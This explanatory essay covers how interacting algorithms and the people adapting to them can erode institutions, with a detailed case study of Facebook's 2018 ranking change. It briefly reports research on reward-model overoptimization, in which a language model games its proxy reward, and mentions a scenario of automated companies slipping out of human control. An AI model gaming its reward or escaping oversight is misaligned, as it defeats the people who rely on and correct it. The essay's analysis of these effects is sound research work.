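# How interacting algorithms can erode social institutions

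## Background: how separate optimizers can cause harm that none of them intends

Companies now leave many routine decisions to programs, such as which posts a social network user sees first, what to charge for petrol this afternoon, and when to sell shares. Each program works towards a goal that its owner chose, such as more comments, a higher margin or a cheaper trade. Researchers in several fields suspect that these programs, together with the politicians, publishers, sellers and traders who adjust to them, can cause harm that nobody intended, such as dividing an electorate or disrupting a stock market. Political polarization on social media is the best-known case, though it is much disputed. Other cases concern prices and share trading.

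### Optimizers, proxies and institutions

An optimizer is a program, person or organisation that keeps changing what it does to raise some measured quantity. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes the mathematical version. A designer specifies the variables *x* that may change, the constraints on them and an objective *f(x)*. The optimizer then searches the permitted values of *x* for the one with the best *f(x)*. Anything left out of both the objective and the constraints has no influence on the result. In the paper's example, an office assigns time slots at the water cooler to reduce waiting times. Waiting times fall, but colleagues also have fewer chance conversations, which the objective did not include, and collaboration suffers.

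The lost conversations are an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Economists also use the word for benefits to outsiders. Governments sometimes correct a harmful externality by charging those who cause it, as a carbon tax does. That works only if somebody can measure the harm and knows whom to charge, which are both difficult when the harm is, say, a coarser political debate.

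An optimizer usually raises a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for what is actually wanted. For example, a social network cannot observe whether a post was worth a user's time, but it can count engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, commenting, sharing or watching. Its ranking algorithm, which chooses and orders what each user sees, can then favour the posts that seem likely to get the most engagement.

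A social institution is a lasting set of shared rules and practices that serves a function in society. Erosion is a measurable decline in how well the institution serves that function while its outward form remains. Elections can take place on schedule, newspapers can appear every morning and shops can post their prices while the institutions behind them work poorly, so a claim of erosion needs a measure of how well the institution serves its function.

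Party competition is supposed to offer voters a real choice and a peaceful way to remove a government. One warning sign would be parties that take positions or a tone their own voters dislike. Another is rising affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys often ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100, and a voter who gives her own party 80 and the rival 20 has a gap of 60. A wide gap becomes evidence of erosion if, for example, voters stop punishing misconduct on their own side. The gap alone is not erosion, since people may have good reasons for their dislike.

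The press should find out what is happening in public life and report it accurately. Researchers can assess this by counting original reports, checking error rates and testing what readers know. Price competition should keep prices near costs, so the natural measure is the seller's margin. Economists look for supracompetitive prices, which are higher than competition between independent sellers would produce. They cannot observe the competitive price directly, so they estimate it from a comparable market or an earlier period, and much of the argument in pricing cases is about that estimate. A financial market should let people trade at prices that reflect what is known about an asset. Researchers can measure the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, the number of shares a trader can sell before the price moves, and the difference between a trade's price and the prices a few minutes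 before and after.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout that starts with an error in an automated power grid, from processes that slowly weaken a society. Its prominent example of the slow kind is polarization driven by social media. The paper treats this effect as established, but the evidence is divided.

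### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

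Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimizing a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. The simplest requires only a noisy measure, *M = G + noise*, where *G* is the true goal. Suppose an employer hires on a test whose score is ability plus luck, and the two vary equally and independently. Applicants who score four points above average then have, on average, two points of extra ability and two of luck. The test still helps, but the applicants' advantage in ability is only half their advantage in score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of picking a basketball team by height alone.

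Extremal Goodhart is harder to predict. The optimizer pushes the measure into a range nobody had observed, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Building many windmills where the wind is strong slows the wind, and a teacher who alters grades does not improve learning. The remaining variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves other parties with their own goals.

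El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the amount of harm depends critically on the "tail" of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often the gap is extremely large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three cases. If very good outcomes are more common than very large errors, the top-scoring options are mostly good and optimizing stays useful (the benign case). As large errors become relatively more common, they make up more of the top-scoring options, and further optimizing becomes first useless (weak Goodhart) and then harmful (strong Goodhart). For a ranking algorithm, the outcome depends on whether the posts with the very highest comment counts are unusually worthwhile or unusually enraging. Theory cannot settle this, so someone has to examine the posts.

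In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized a language model's answers against a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. This proxy score kept rising, while the score from a separate "gold" standard peaked and then fell. They explain that this could happen, for example, if informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and selecting for high scores yields longer answers that are no better. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the gold standard was itself a fixed model standing in for human judges, so applying the result to real products is an inference.

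### Adaptation, competition and speed

Unlike the reward-model experiment, social institutions involve people who notice what earns a reward and try to get it. In a story from colonial India, which may be legend, the authorities paid for dead cobras and some residents began to breed them. The University of Bonn (2023) recounts a similar case in which a city offered a bounty on rat tails. Tailless rats then turned up all over the city, presumably because the catchers had spared them to breed. Under Donald Campbell's version of Goodhart's law, the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the process it was meant to monitor.

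A proxy measure can drift away from its goal even if nobody cheats. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that selection on an imperfect proxy is enough to create pressure towards this drift. For example, a school system might promote teachers whose pupils do well in standardised tests. If some teachers happen to drill test questions, their methods spread, and after some years the scores measure education less well, although every teacher may have acted in good faith. John and colleagues add that the failure is often only partial, so the test scores would still carry some information.

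Adaptation also makes the effects of a change harder to measure. The system-wide effect appears only after everyone has adapted, including those who produce content or set prices. An experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand users leaves the habits of politicians and publishers largely unchanged, so it can miss most of that effect, whether it is positive or negative.

Why would someone who dislikes the result still take part? Suppose two newspapers share 100 readers and each must choose between sober and provocative headlines.

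| | Paper B stays sober | Paper B provokes |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper A stays sober** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 70 |
| **Paper A provokes** | A 70, B 30 | A 45, B 45 |

Each paper gains readers by provoking, whatever the other does. So both provoke, ten readers give up on newspapers, and each paper ends up with 45 readers instead of the 50 it would have had if both had stayed sober. If one editor stays sober on principle while the other paper provokes, the sober paper drops to 30 readers, and its editor may be replaced by someone less principled. The table also leaves out the externality, which is the harm to everyone affected by what the remaining readers now believe.

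Pressure to compromise safety can also come from inside an organisation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. But where customers can see and value safety or accuracy, firms may compete to provide more of it.

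Speed adds a different risk, because programs that respond to each other's outputs can form a feedback loop that may run far before anyone checks it. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to 24 million dollars. Suppose, for example, that one program always sets its price 1 per cent below its rival's, while the rival always sets its own 25 per cent above. Each full round multiplies both prices by about 1.24, so a book that starts at 50 dollars passes a million in fewer than fifty rounds. Either rule looks reasonable alone, but a human shop assistant would have stopped raising the price at 200 dollars. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that financial traders are in a worse position, because competition obliges them to use programs much faster than the people who oversee them. Their main example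 is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010.

### Failures that need more than one party

Testing a system on its own can often reveal its faults, but a system that passes every test may still fail when it interacts with others. The combined result can be bad even if each system behaves well. Manheim (2019) tried to classify these failures in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well in some circumstances acts against its own interest because of what other agents do, whether or not malice is involved.

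Accidental steering occurs when several agents change a shared system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and together push it to a point where raising their measures no longer serves their goals. In Manheim's basic model, raising the measure serves the goal up to a threshold and harms it beyond that. If the threshold is 10 and each agent pushes by 4, two agents are harmless, but a third brings the total to 12, and all three then damage what they wanted to improve. In a variant of the model, each agent controls a different variable and cannot see the others', so even agents who want to cooperate have no obvious way to stay below the threshold. Overfishing is similar, in that each fleet watches the stock in its own waters while the population as a whole approaches collapse.

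Manheim uses "coordination failure" to mean that agents clash although their goals are compatible. In his model, bidders compete for a fixed resource, which is divided in proportion to their bids. If two laboratories have 10 units of money each and both bid 1, each gets half of the resource and has 9 units left to use it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 units left. Researchers can lose months to competing grant applications in the same way, even when every applicant wants the same science done. The situation can be stable because a laboratory that cuts its bid alone gets a smaller share. Citing the political economist Elinor Ostrom, Manheim says that resolving the conflict requires people to notice it and be able to devise a reliable mechanism for limiting it.

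His other three classes involve an opponent. In adversarial optimization, one party exploits the known behavior of another's system. The energy company Enron did this legally when it timed plant maintenance to move prices in an automated electricity market. Input spoofing and filtering means feeding a system false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hiding true evidence from it. Goal co-option means taking control of the machinery that the victim's system runs on.

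Hammond and colleagues divide the field differently, by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. In their scheme, miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Either rule works if every driver follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

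Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. The two newspapers are in conflict in this sense, though neither attacks the other. The same is true of the language models in GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. Those models date from 2024 or before, and newer ones may do better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, but they do not expect the same of conflict, because more capable agents may pursue their separate interests more effectively.

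Collusion differs from the other cases because the agents cause harm by cooperating. Sellers whose programs learn to keep prices high succeed by their own measure, while their customers pay more. Manheim's definition requires that an agent harm its own outcome, so it would exclude successful collusion, which harms only outsiders. Optimizers can erode an institution either by damaging something they themselves need or by prospering while they harm outsiders.

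### Structural risk and processes without a driver

Discussions of dangerous technology tend to divide harm into misuse, which someone intends, and accidents, in which a system malfunctions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that this division leaves out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people act, or when existing incentives shape how people build and use it. They give the example of the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables may have forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if they did, they did so without being misused or malfunctioning.

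The working test for structural risk is whether the danger would fall if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations it would stay about the same. They compare searching for a culprit to asking which event set off an avalanche, when the better question is what made the slope so steep.

In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted a drawback of the comparison. To him, "structural" implies that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber crash is a good reason for caution, because the structural pressure was real but identifiable engineers also switched off a brake. The category's boundaries are also loose, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) warns that they become vague if the term means only that structural causes were especially important.

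The same essay treats structural risk as essentially the idea behind a second term, the robust agent-agnostic process. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It refers to a process that continues no matter which actors carry out its steps, and that is hard to stop by changing one actor. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because people drift between the front and the back, and whoever is in front navigates. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

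Critch suggests that a control loop keeps such a process on course. A thermostat is a familiar example. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and corrects the difference. In the walking group, control is spread across all the members, because each person adjusts when they notice the group drifting apart. Competition can work the same way. A firm that produces more slowly than its rivals loses customers until it speeds up or closes, without any official having to intervene. Critch uses this idea to explain fictional futures such as the Production Web, in which automated companies slip out of human control, but he does not consider all such processes bad. He also argues that the actors and the process can both be to blame for the same event. The two explanations suggest different remedies: better behaviour by each actor, or weaker competitive pressure on all of them.

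Whether a real process fits the definition is an empirical question. In the restaurant example, some groups include a person who chose the place and holds the booking. If she cancels, the walk ends, even if the others keep together. A company that writes the ranking algorithm for hundreds of millions of people might be like any other walker, or it might be like the person with the booking, able to end the process on its own.

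### Causing, knowing and being able to stop

"Responsible" has at least three meanings in these disputes. A person or company is causally responsible if their conduct made a difference to the harm. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame, which depends on what they knew or should have known and what else they could reasonably have done. They are legally responsible if a court or regulator can penalize them or order them to pay compensation under the rules in force.

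Even causation is hard to assign when several parties contribute to a harm. Under the usual test, the but-for test, an actor caused a harm if it would not have happened without that actor's conduct. In the earlier example, each agent pushes by 4 towards a threshold of 10. With three agents, the harm disappears if any one withdraws, so each is a but-for cause. With four, the total is 16 and the harm occurs even if one withdraws, so none of them is a but-for cause, although together they push harder than before. Scholars of responsibility call a wider version of this difficulty the problem of many hands.

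Any case therefore raises three separate questions: who caused the harm, who knew about it, and who could have prevented it alone. The answers can differ. The Uber engineers who disabled the brake contributed to a death, knew they were sacrificing safety, and could have left the brake on at some risk to their careers. Each of the four agents at the threshold contributes to the harm, perhaps without knowing that the others exist, and none can prevent it by withdrawing. A claim that no single actor could have prevented a harm concerns only the third question, so it can be true even if everyone involved knew what was happening.

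## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the parties and publishers that adapted to it

In January 2018 Facebook changed the program that orders its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where users spend most of their time on the site, to get people to interact more. By the spring of 2019 its own researchers were reporting complaints from political parties and publishers, who said that the new ranking rewarded anger and that they had adjusted their posts to suit it. These reports became public after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed a large collection of internal documents in 2021. The documents are good evidence of what Facebook had heard and what its staff proposed, but weaker evidence of how the change affected politics, because much of their information about parties comes from the parties themselves.

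### A points system for meaningful interaction

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped it. Hagey and Horwitz, citing internal memos, reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, September 2021) that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. Facebook's teams never worked out why the numbers fell, though they suspected that the spread of video and other professional content contributed.

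Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave a different reason in public. He cited research finding that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and said Facebook would now promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He presented this as a sacrifice, predicting that time spent on Facebook would fall. The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, one employee spoke of an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

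As its proxy for meaningful interaction, Facebook counted points.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The ranking program estimated how likely each user was to respond to a post, and gave these estimates more weight than other factors. In a much simplified version, a post's score for one user would be the chance of a like, plus 5 times the chance of a reaction, plus 30 times the chance of a comment. A holiday photo with a 40 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A political insult with a 5 per cent chance of a like, a 10 per cent chance of an angry reaction and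 a 5 per cent chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.05. The multipliers would narrow the gap if the photo came from a friend and the insult from a stranger, but a comment adds so many points that a post few people like can still rank high.

Another component, which staff called "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the program predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Two posts that interested a user equally could therefore rank differently because strangers were likely to argue about one of them.

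The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the site had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. One memo recorded that users found posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had become worse.

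### What publishers did

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. He cited a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks that, according to its headline, nearly every white person has made. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, the comments alone earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers. News videos and articles about self-care or animals struggled to reach people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and said junk science and gross images also did well.

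BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and so had an interest in getting the ranking changed, but its complaint matches what NewsWhip, an outside company that tracks social media, found a few months later. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) summarised NewsWhip's figures. Engagement with news in early 2019 was 50 per cent higher than in 2018, "angry" was the most common reaction to political content, and abortion, religion and guns were prominent subjects. The most-shared story of the year so far was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be in the Waco area of Texas. Because its headline said "In Our Area", people far from Waco probably shared it as local news. Nieman Lab cautioned that such stories might have become popular regardless of the ranking.

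Many publishers also lost readers. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore comparing the first half of 2018 with the previous six months. Traffic fell by 13 per cent at BuzzFeed, 12 per cent at ABC News, 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at Topix, a site known for its local forums. Topix's former chief executive said that Facebook had been its main source of visitors.

It is less clear how much of this the January change caused. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) compared the visits that 136 news sites received from Facebook with those they received from Twitter, which did not change its ranking at the time. After Facebook began to favour friends and family, its referrals fell by about 4 per cent relative to Twitter's, with a margin of error from a fall of roughly 19 per cent to a rise of roughly 14 per cent. They therefore found no measurable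 effect, but their data end in March 2018 and cannot rule out a loss as large as BuzzFeed's. A less well-known change in December 2017, which demoted posts that beg for likes and shares, reduced referrals by about 14 per cent. The Comscore comparison also covers that change. Referrals from both platforms rose at the end of 2017 and dropped in the new year, so a simple before-and-after figure may exaggerate the damage.

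The lost traffic shows that publishers depended on Facebook, but it is not by itself erosion of the press. A site can lose half its visitors without publishing anything less accurate, and some of those visitors may have gone somewhere better. More than a dozen publishing executives told the Journal that the change, after years of shifting policies, had convinced them they could no longer rely on Facebook for readers. An editor who depends on Facebook traffic has a strong reason to publish whatever the ranking currently favours. Peretti described that pressure at BuzzFeed in his email, but he did not say how many worthwhile stories the company dropped because of it.

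### What parties told Facebook

Facebook researchers recorded the parties' complaints in an internal report in April 2019, after talking to politicians in the European Union. The best-known passage is about Poland, where the social media managers of one unnamed party estimated that they had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm".

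In Spain, parties ran sophisticated operations to spread their posts and had learned that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. They said they tried not to make such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions as well as their tone. The shift in positions matters more for party competition. If a party adopts positions because they spread well on Facebook, it may offer voters a choice that fewer of them want.

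Polish campaigners later described the same incentive to journalists. A Washington Post report from Warsaw, carried by Stars and Stripes in October 2021, quoted Anna Sikora of the left-wing party Razem as saying that "Facebook wants blood". Razem's posts reached many people when they quoted a stupid statement by an opponent, but its other posts mostly reached existing supporters. Experiments with groups and short videos had not helped much. The far-right Confederation party did not complain about the ranking. The head of its social media team called it a "hate algorithm" but thought the party was good at emotional messages. The party credited Facebook with most of its success in entering parliament in 2019.

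### Why two parties might both turn negative

An invented example shows how parties that would rather stay positive could both end up attacking. Parties A and B each choose the tone of their posts. The numbers combine the attention and voter goodwill a party gets from its choice, with A's result first.

| Choices | Before the ranking change | After the ranking change |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay positive | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
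| A attacks, B stays positive | 4, 4 | 7, 2 |
| A stays positive, B attacks | 4, 4 | 2, 7 |
| Both attack | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Before the change, each party does better by staying positive, whatever the other does. If B is positive, A gets 5 by staying positive and 4 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 4 by staying positive and 3 by attacking too. So both parties stay positive and get 5 each.

The new ranking gives a lone attacker far more attention and its target less. If B is positive, A now gets 7 by attacking instead of 5. If B attacks, A gets 3 by attacking back and only 2 by staying positive. B faces the same choice, so both attack and get 3. Each is worse off than before, and neither can fix this alone, because a party that returns to positive posts drops from 3 to 2.

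Unlike the newspapers in the earlier example, which were in such a trap from the start, these parties fall into it because the platform changed the rewards, so the platform can also get them out. A partial repair may fail, though. Suppose the platform cuts a lone attacker's result from 7 back to 4 but leaves the target's at 2. Two positive parties would have no reason to start attacking, since each gets 5 now and would get 4 by attacking alone. But two parties already attacking would have no reason to stop, since each gets 3 now and would get 2 by stopping alone. To make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, the platform must also raise the target's result above 3.

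The example assumes that the parties were positive at first, that both dislike a negative contest, and that the ranking caused the change in rewards. The Confederation clearly does not fit the second assumption, and Polish data cast some doubt on the first.

### The contrary evidence

Dominik Batorski founded the Polish analytics firm Sotrender and met Facebook's team when it visited Warsaw. His firm's analysis of public data supports part of the parties' account. After 2018, negative posts by major Polish parties were more likely to be shared widely, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before.

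The ranking change explains the parties' own behavior less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned negative when it lost power in 2015, more than two years before the change. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. A simpler explanation for both is that opposition parties attack the government and governments advertise their achievements. If the unnamed party in Facebook's report was Civic Platform, its staff may have blamed the ranking for a habit they already had. Civic Platform would not say whether it was the party in question, and Law and Justice declined to be interviewed.

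Batorski's data cover only official pages, and he pointed out that much of the online fighting happened elsewhere. Law and Justice, for example, campaigned against LGBT "ideology" but did not mention this on its main account. The party may have adapted by keeping that page cheerful while allies did the attacking, which the figures would miss, but nobody has shown this. The Polish evidence supports the claim that the rewards for negative posts increased after 2018, but not the claim that the largest parties became more negative as a result.

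The evidence from Spain is also hard to attribute to the ranking change. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from the autumn of 2021, the company added that polarization had fallen in several countries where many people use social media, and that misinformation also circulates on messaging services that do not rank anything.

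These are good arguments against the idea that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but the parties complained only that one change in 2018 had made attacks more rewarding. A decades-long American trend neither confirms nor refutes that. The memo even conceded that the change made users more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views, which is part of the mechanism the parties described.

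Another of Facebook's objections is harder to answer. When an analysis of one week in 2020 found that the Confederation had published the 14 most popular posts by Polish parties, the company replied that reactions and comments do not show how many people saw a post. That is correct, and it also applies to Batorski's figures. But Facebook knew how many people saw each post and did not make those numbers public, so it could dismiss outside estimates without publishing better ones.

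### Studies of the change

Researchers have since looked for abrupt changes in American and Italian data around January 2018. However, anything else that happened around that time can look like an effect of the ranking change. The United States held a bitter midterm election later that year, and Facebook introduced a separate update in January 2018 that favoured news sources users trusted.

The most detailed study of news is *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, by Callum Shaw, an economist at the London School of Economics. Shaw used Meta's own counts of views and shares for about 811,000 articles from 35 American outlets between January 2017 and January 2019. He divided the outlets by how reliable the public had rated them in a 2017 survey. Sharing of the two groups' articles had moved in parallel before the ranking change. Afterward, it rose by about a fifth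 for the outlets rated less reliable and fell by about a fifth for those rated more reliable. The gap did not appear in the outlets' overall web traffic or in Google searches for them, so a general shift in public taste is an unlikely explanation.

Shaw also measured how much more strongly sharing connected users of similar politics than users of different politics. This measure roughly doubled at the time of the change. People who saw an article became more likely to share it if it matched their politics, perhaps because they expected a friendlier audience. This happened even though Facebook showed them fewer posts from the publishers they had chosen to follow, which made their feeds slightly less like-minded overall.

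Shaw attributes the results to the closer links between similar users. But the same update also gave large bonuses to comments and reshares, so its timing cannot show which change caused the results. His evidence that the update changed which news spread is therefore stronger than his evidence about why. Shaw himself advises caution about his finding that divisive articles gained shares, because he used a language model to rate how divisive the headlines were.

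Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) found a different kind of adaptation in what pages published. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, they recorded which public pages and groups 1,115 American users followed, collected 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups, and forecast how the posts would have developed without the 2018 change. The political share of posts was 15.5 per cent above the forecast in the first year and 22.1 per cent above it by the fourth. These are relative figures, so if the forecast share was 20 per cent, the actual share in the first year would be about 23 per cent. The share rose because other posts became scarcer, while the number of political posts hardly changed.

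Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering non-political posts out of the feed. But they collected posts from the source pages and did not observe the ranked feed, so it seems more likely that the pages published less. A gardening page that loses its audience, for example, may post less often. Politics would then make up more of the conversation even if nobody had become angrier. The first-year figure is more reliable than the later one because forecasts are less reliable over four years, especially when the period includes a pandemic and a presidential election.

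Evidence about parties is more limited. In June 2022 Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* described a study of posts by local American party organisations. In the first half of 2019, shares of Republican posts had doubled relative to shares of Democratic ones, although the Democrats posted more. This did not happen on Twitter. However, the increase began only in the autumn of 2018, and Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called a ranking effect "implausible" because the change had reduced the visibility of public content such as party posts.

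Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, studied what voters think of each other, the outcome that matters most here. In their model, people with more extreme views are more likely to like or share things. In one version, the chance that a user shares an article close to her own opinion is 1 − exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is her distance from the political centre in standard deviations. The chance is 0 at the centre, about 39 per cent at one standard deviation and about 86 per cent at two. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a click with a share adds 1 + *η*. If *η* is 10, a click by a user at the centre adds 1, and a click by a user two standard deviations out adds 9.6 on average. The ranking therefore shows everyone more of what users with more extreme views chose. In the model, raising *η* increases engagement, misinformation and polarization together, and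 a tax on interactions could persuade a platform to lower it.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) offers some support for the model's starting point. It found that comments on American political news followed a strong U-shape, so a larger bonus for comments would favour the two ends. It also found that ideological polarization rose between 2017 and 2020, but its researchers did not think they could establish a direct causal link to the ranking, according to Catalan News' *UPF study finds increase in ideological polarization and biased or false news*.

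Germano and colleagues tested the effect on attitudes with surveys from Italy and the United States. They compared people who formed opinions through the internet, or who used Facebook, with people who did not, before and after the change. The internet and Facebook users moved further towards ideological extremes and affective polarization than the others did. This is the most direct evidence that the change affected voters, but it depends on the assumption that the groups' attitudes would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Internet users may have been drifting apart from other people for reasons unrelated to Facebook. Researchers working with Meta avoided this problem in 2020 by randomly assigning users to different feeds, although by then the 2018 ranking was more than two years old.

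The change probably altered which news people shared on Facebook, and there is reasonable evidence that it rewarded negative political posts. It plausibly affected voters' feelings too, but this is much less certain.

### What each side knew and could do

James Barnes, a former employee, said that Facebook had hoped the change would bring people together and that the platform had become too complex for the company to see how the change might backfire. That may well be true of January 2018, but it does not describe the next two years well. After Peretti's email, a team of data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In April 2019, the month of the report on European parties, one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither follow nor know the original author.

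The staff then turned to downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The company had begun similar changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a plan to extend the change to other content. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

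This condition was hard to meet because MSI counted all comments and reshares, including those from people furious at a post. A fix that prevented some of those quarrels would lower MSI even if it made every user happier. Zuckerberg ruled out only a "material" loss, and he may have believed that the lost interactions would include many valuable ones, but he was judging the fix by the measure that his staff blamed for the problem.

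Facebook did reduce the value of anger in another way, by lowering the points for the angry emoji. The emoji had started at 5 points, like other reactions, and Facebook cut it in stages to 0 by October 2020. A year later, the Confederation's social media chief said he had not noticed much difference. One possible reason is that an angry user who also commented could still produce up to 30 points, so the cut removed only a small part of the reward.

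Parties and publishers also knew what they were doing. The Spanish parties said openly that they attacked their opponents because it worked. Any of them could have stopped, and each is responsible for its own insults. But a party that stopped alone would have lost attention to its rivals, and a general truce would have required parties that were doing well, like the Confederation, to agree. BuzzFeed could likewise have dropped its divisive posts and accepted fewer readers, but Peretti instead wrote to Facebook, which set the points used to rank posts.

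Facebook created the incentive, knew about the complaints by 2019 and could have reduced the incentive without anyone's permission, as it did for civic and health posts. The claim that no single actor could have intervened is therefore wrong about the incentive. Whether Polish or Spanish politics would have become friendlier if Facebook had acted sooner is a separate question. In Poland, Civic Platform had already found its own reasons to attack in 2015, before the ranking change.

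### How Meta has ranked political posts since 2021

Facebook eventually did much of what its staff had proposed, for political content. In February 2021 it announced that it would test showing less of this content because users had complained that there was too much (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). That August it began to give less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. In July 2022 it applied the change everywhere, after concluding that it effectively reduced the amount of politics people saw.

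That conclusion is some of the best evidence in this case because Facebook could vary the weights and observe actual feeds, which outsiders could not. It found that lowering the weights on comments and shares reduced the amount of political content in feeds, so the earlier weights had increased how much of it users saw. The company did not report whether the remaining posts were less hostile.

Zaman and colleagues estimate that the 2021 change reduced the number of political posts from the pages they tracked by only about half a per cent and left the political share of posts unchanged. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news became less visible. A ranking change that reduces the reach of divisive politics can therefore also reduce the reach of journalism. By April 2023 Facebook was relying more on surveys that asked users whether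 posts were informative or worth their time, and it estimated that political content made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw.

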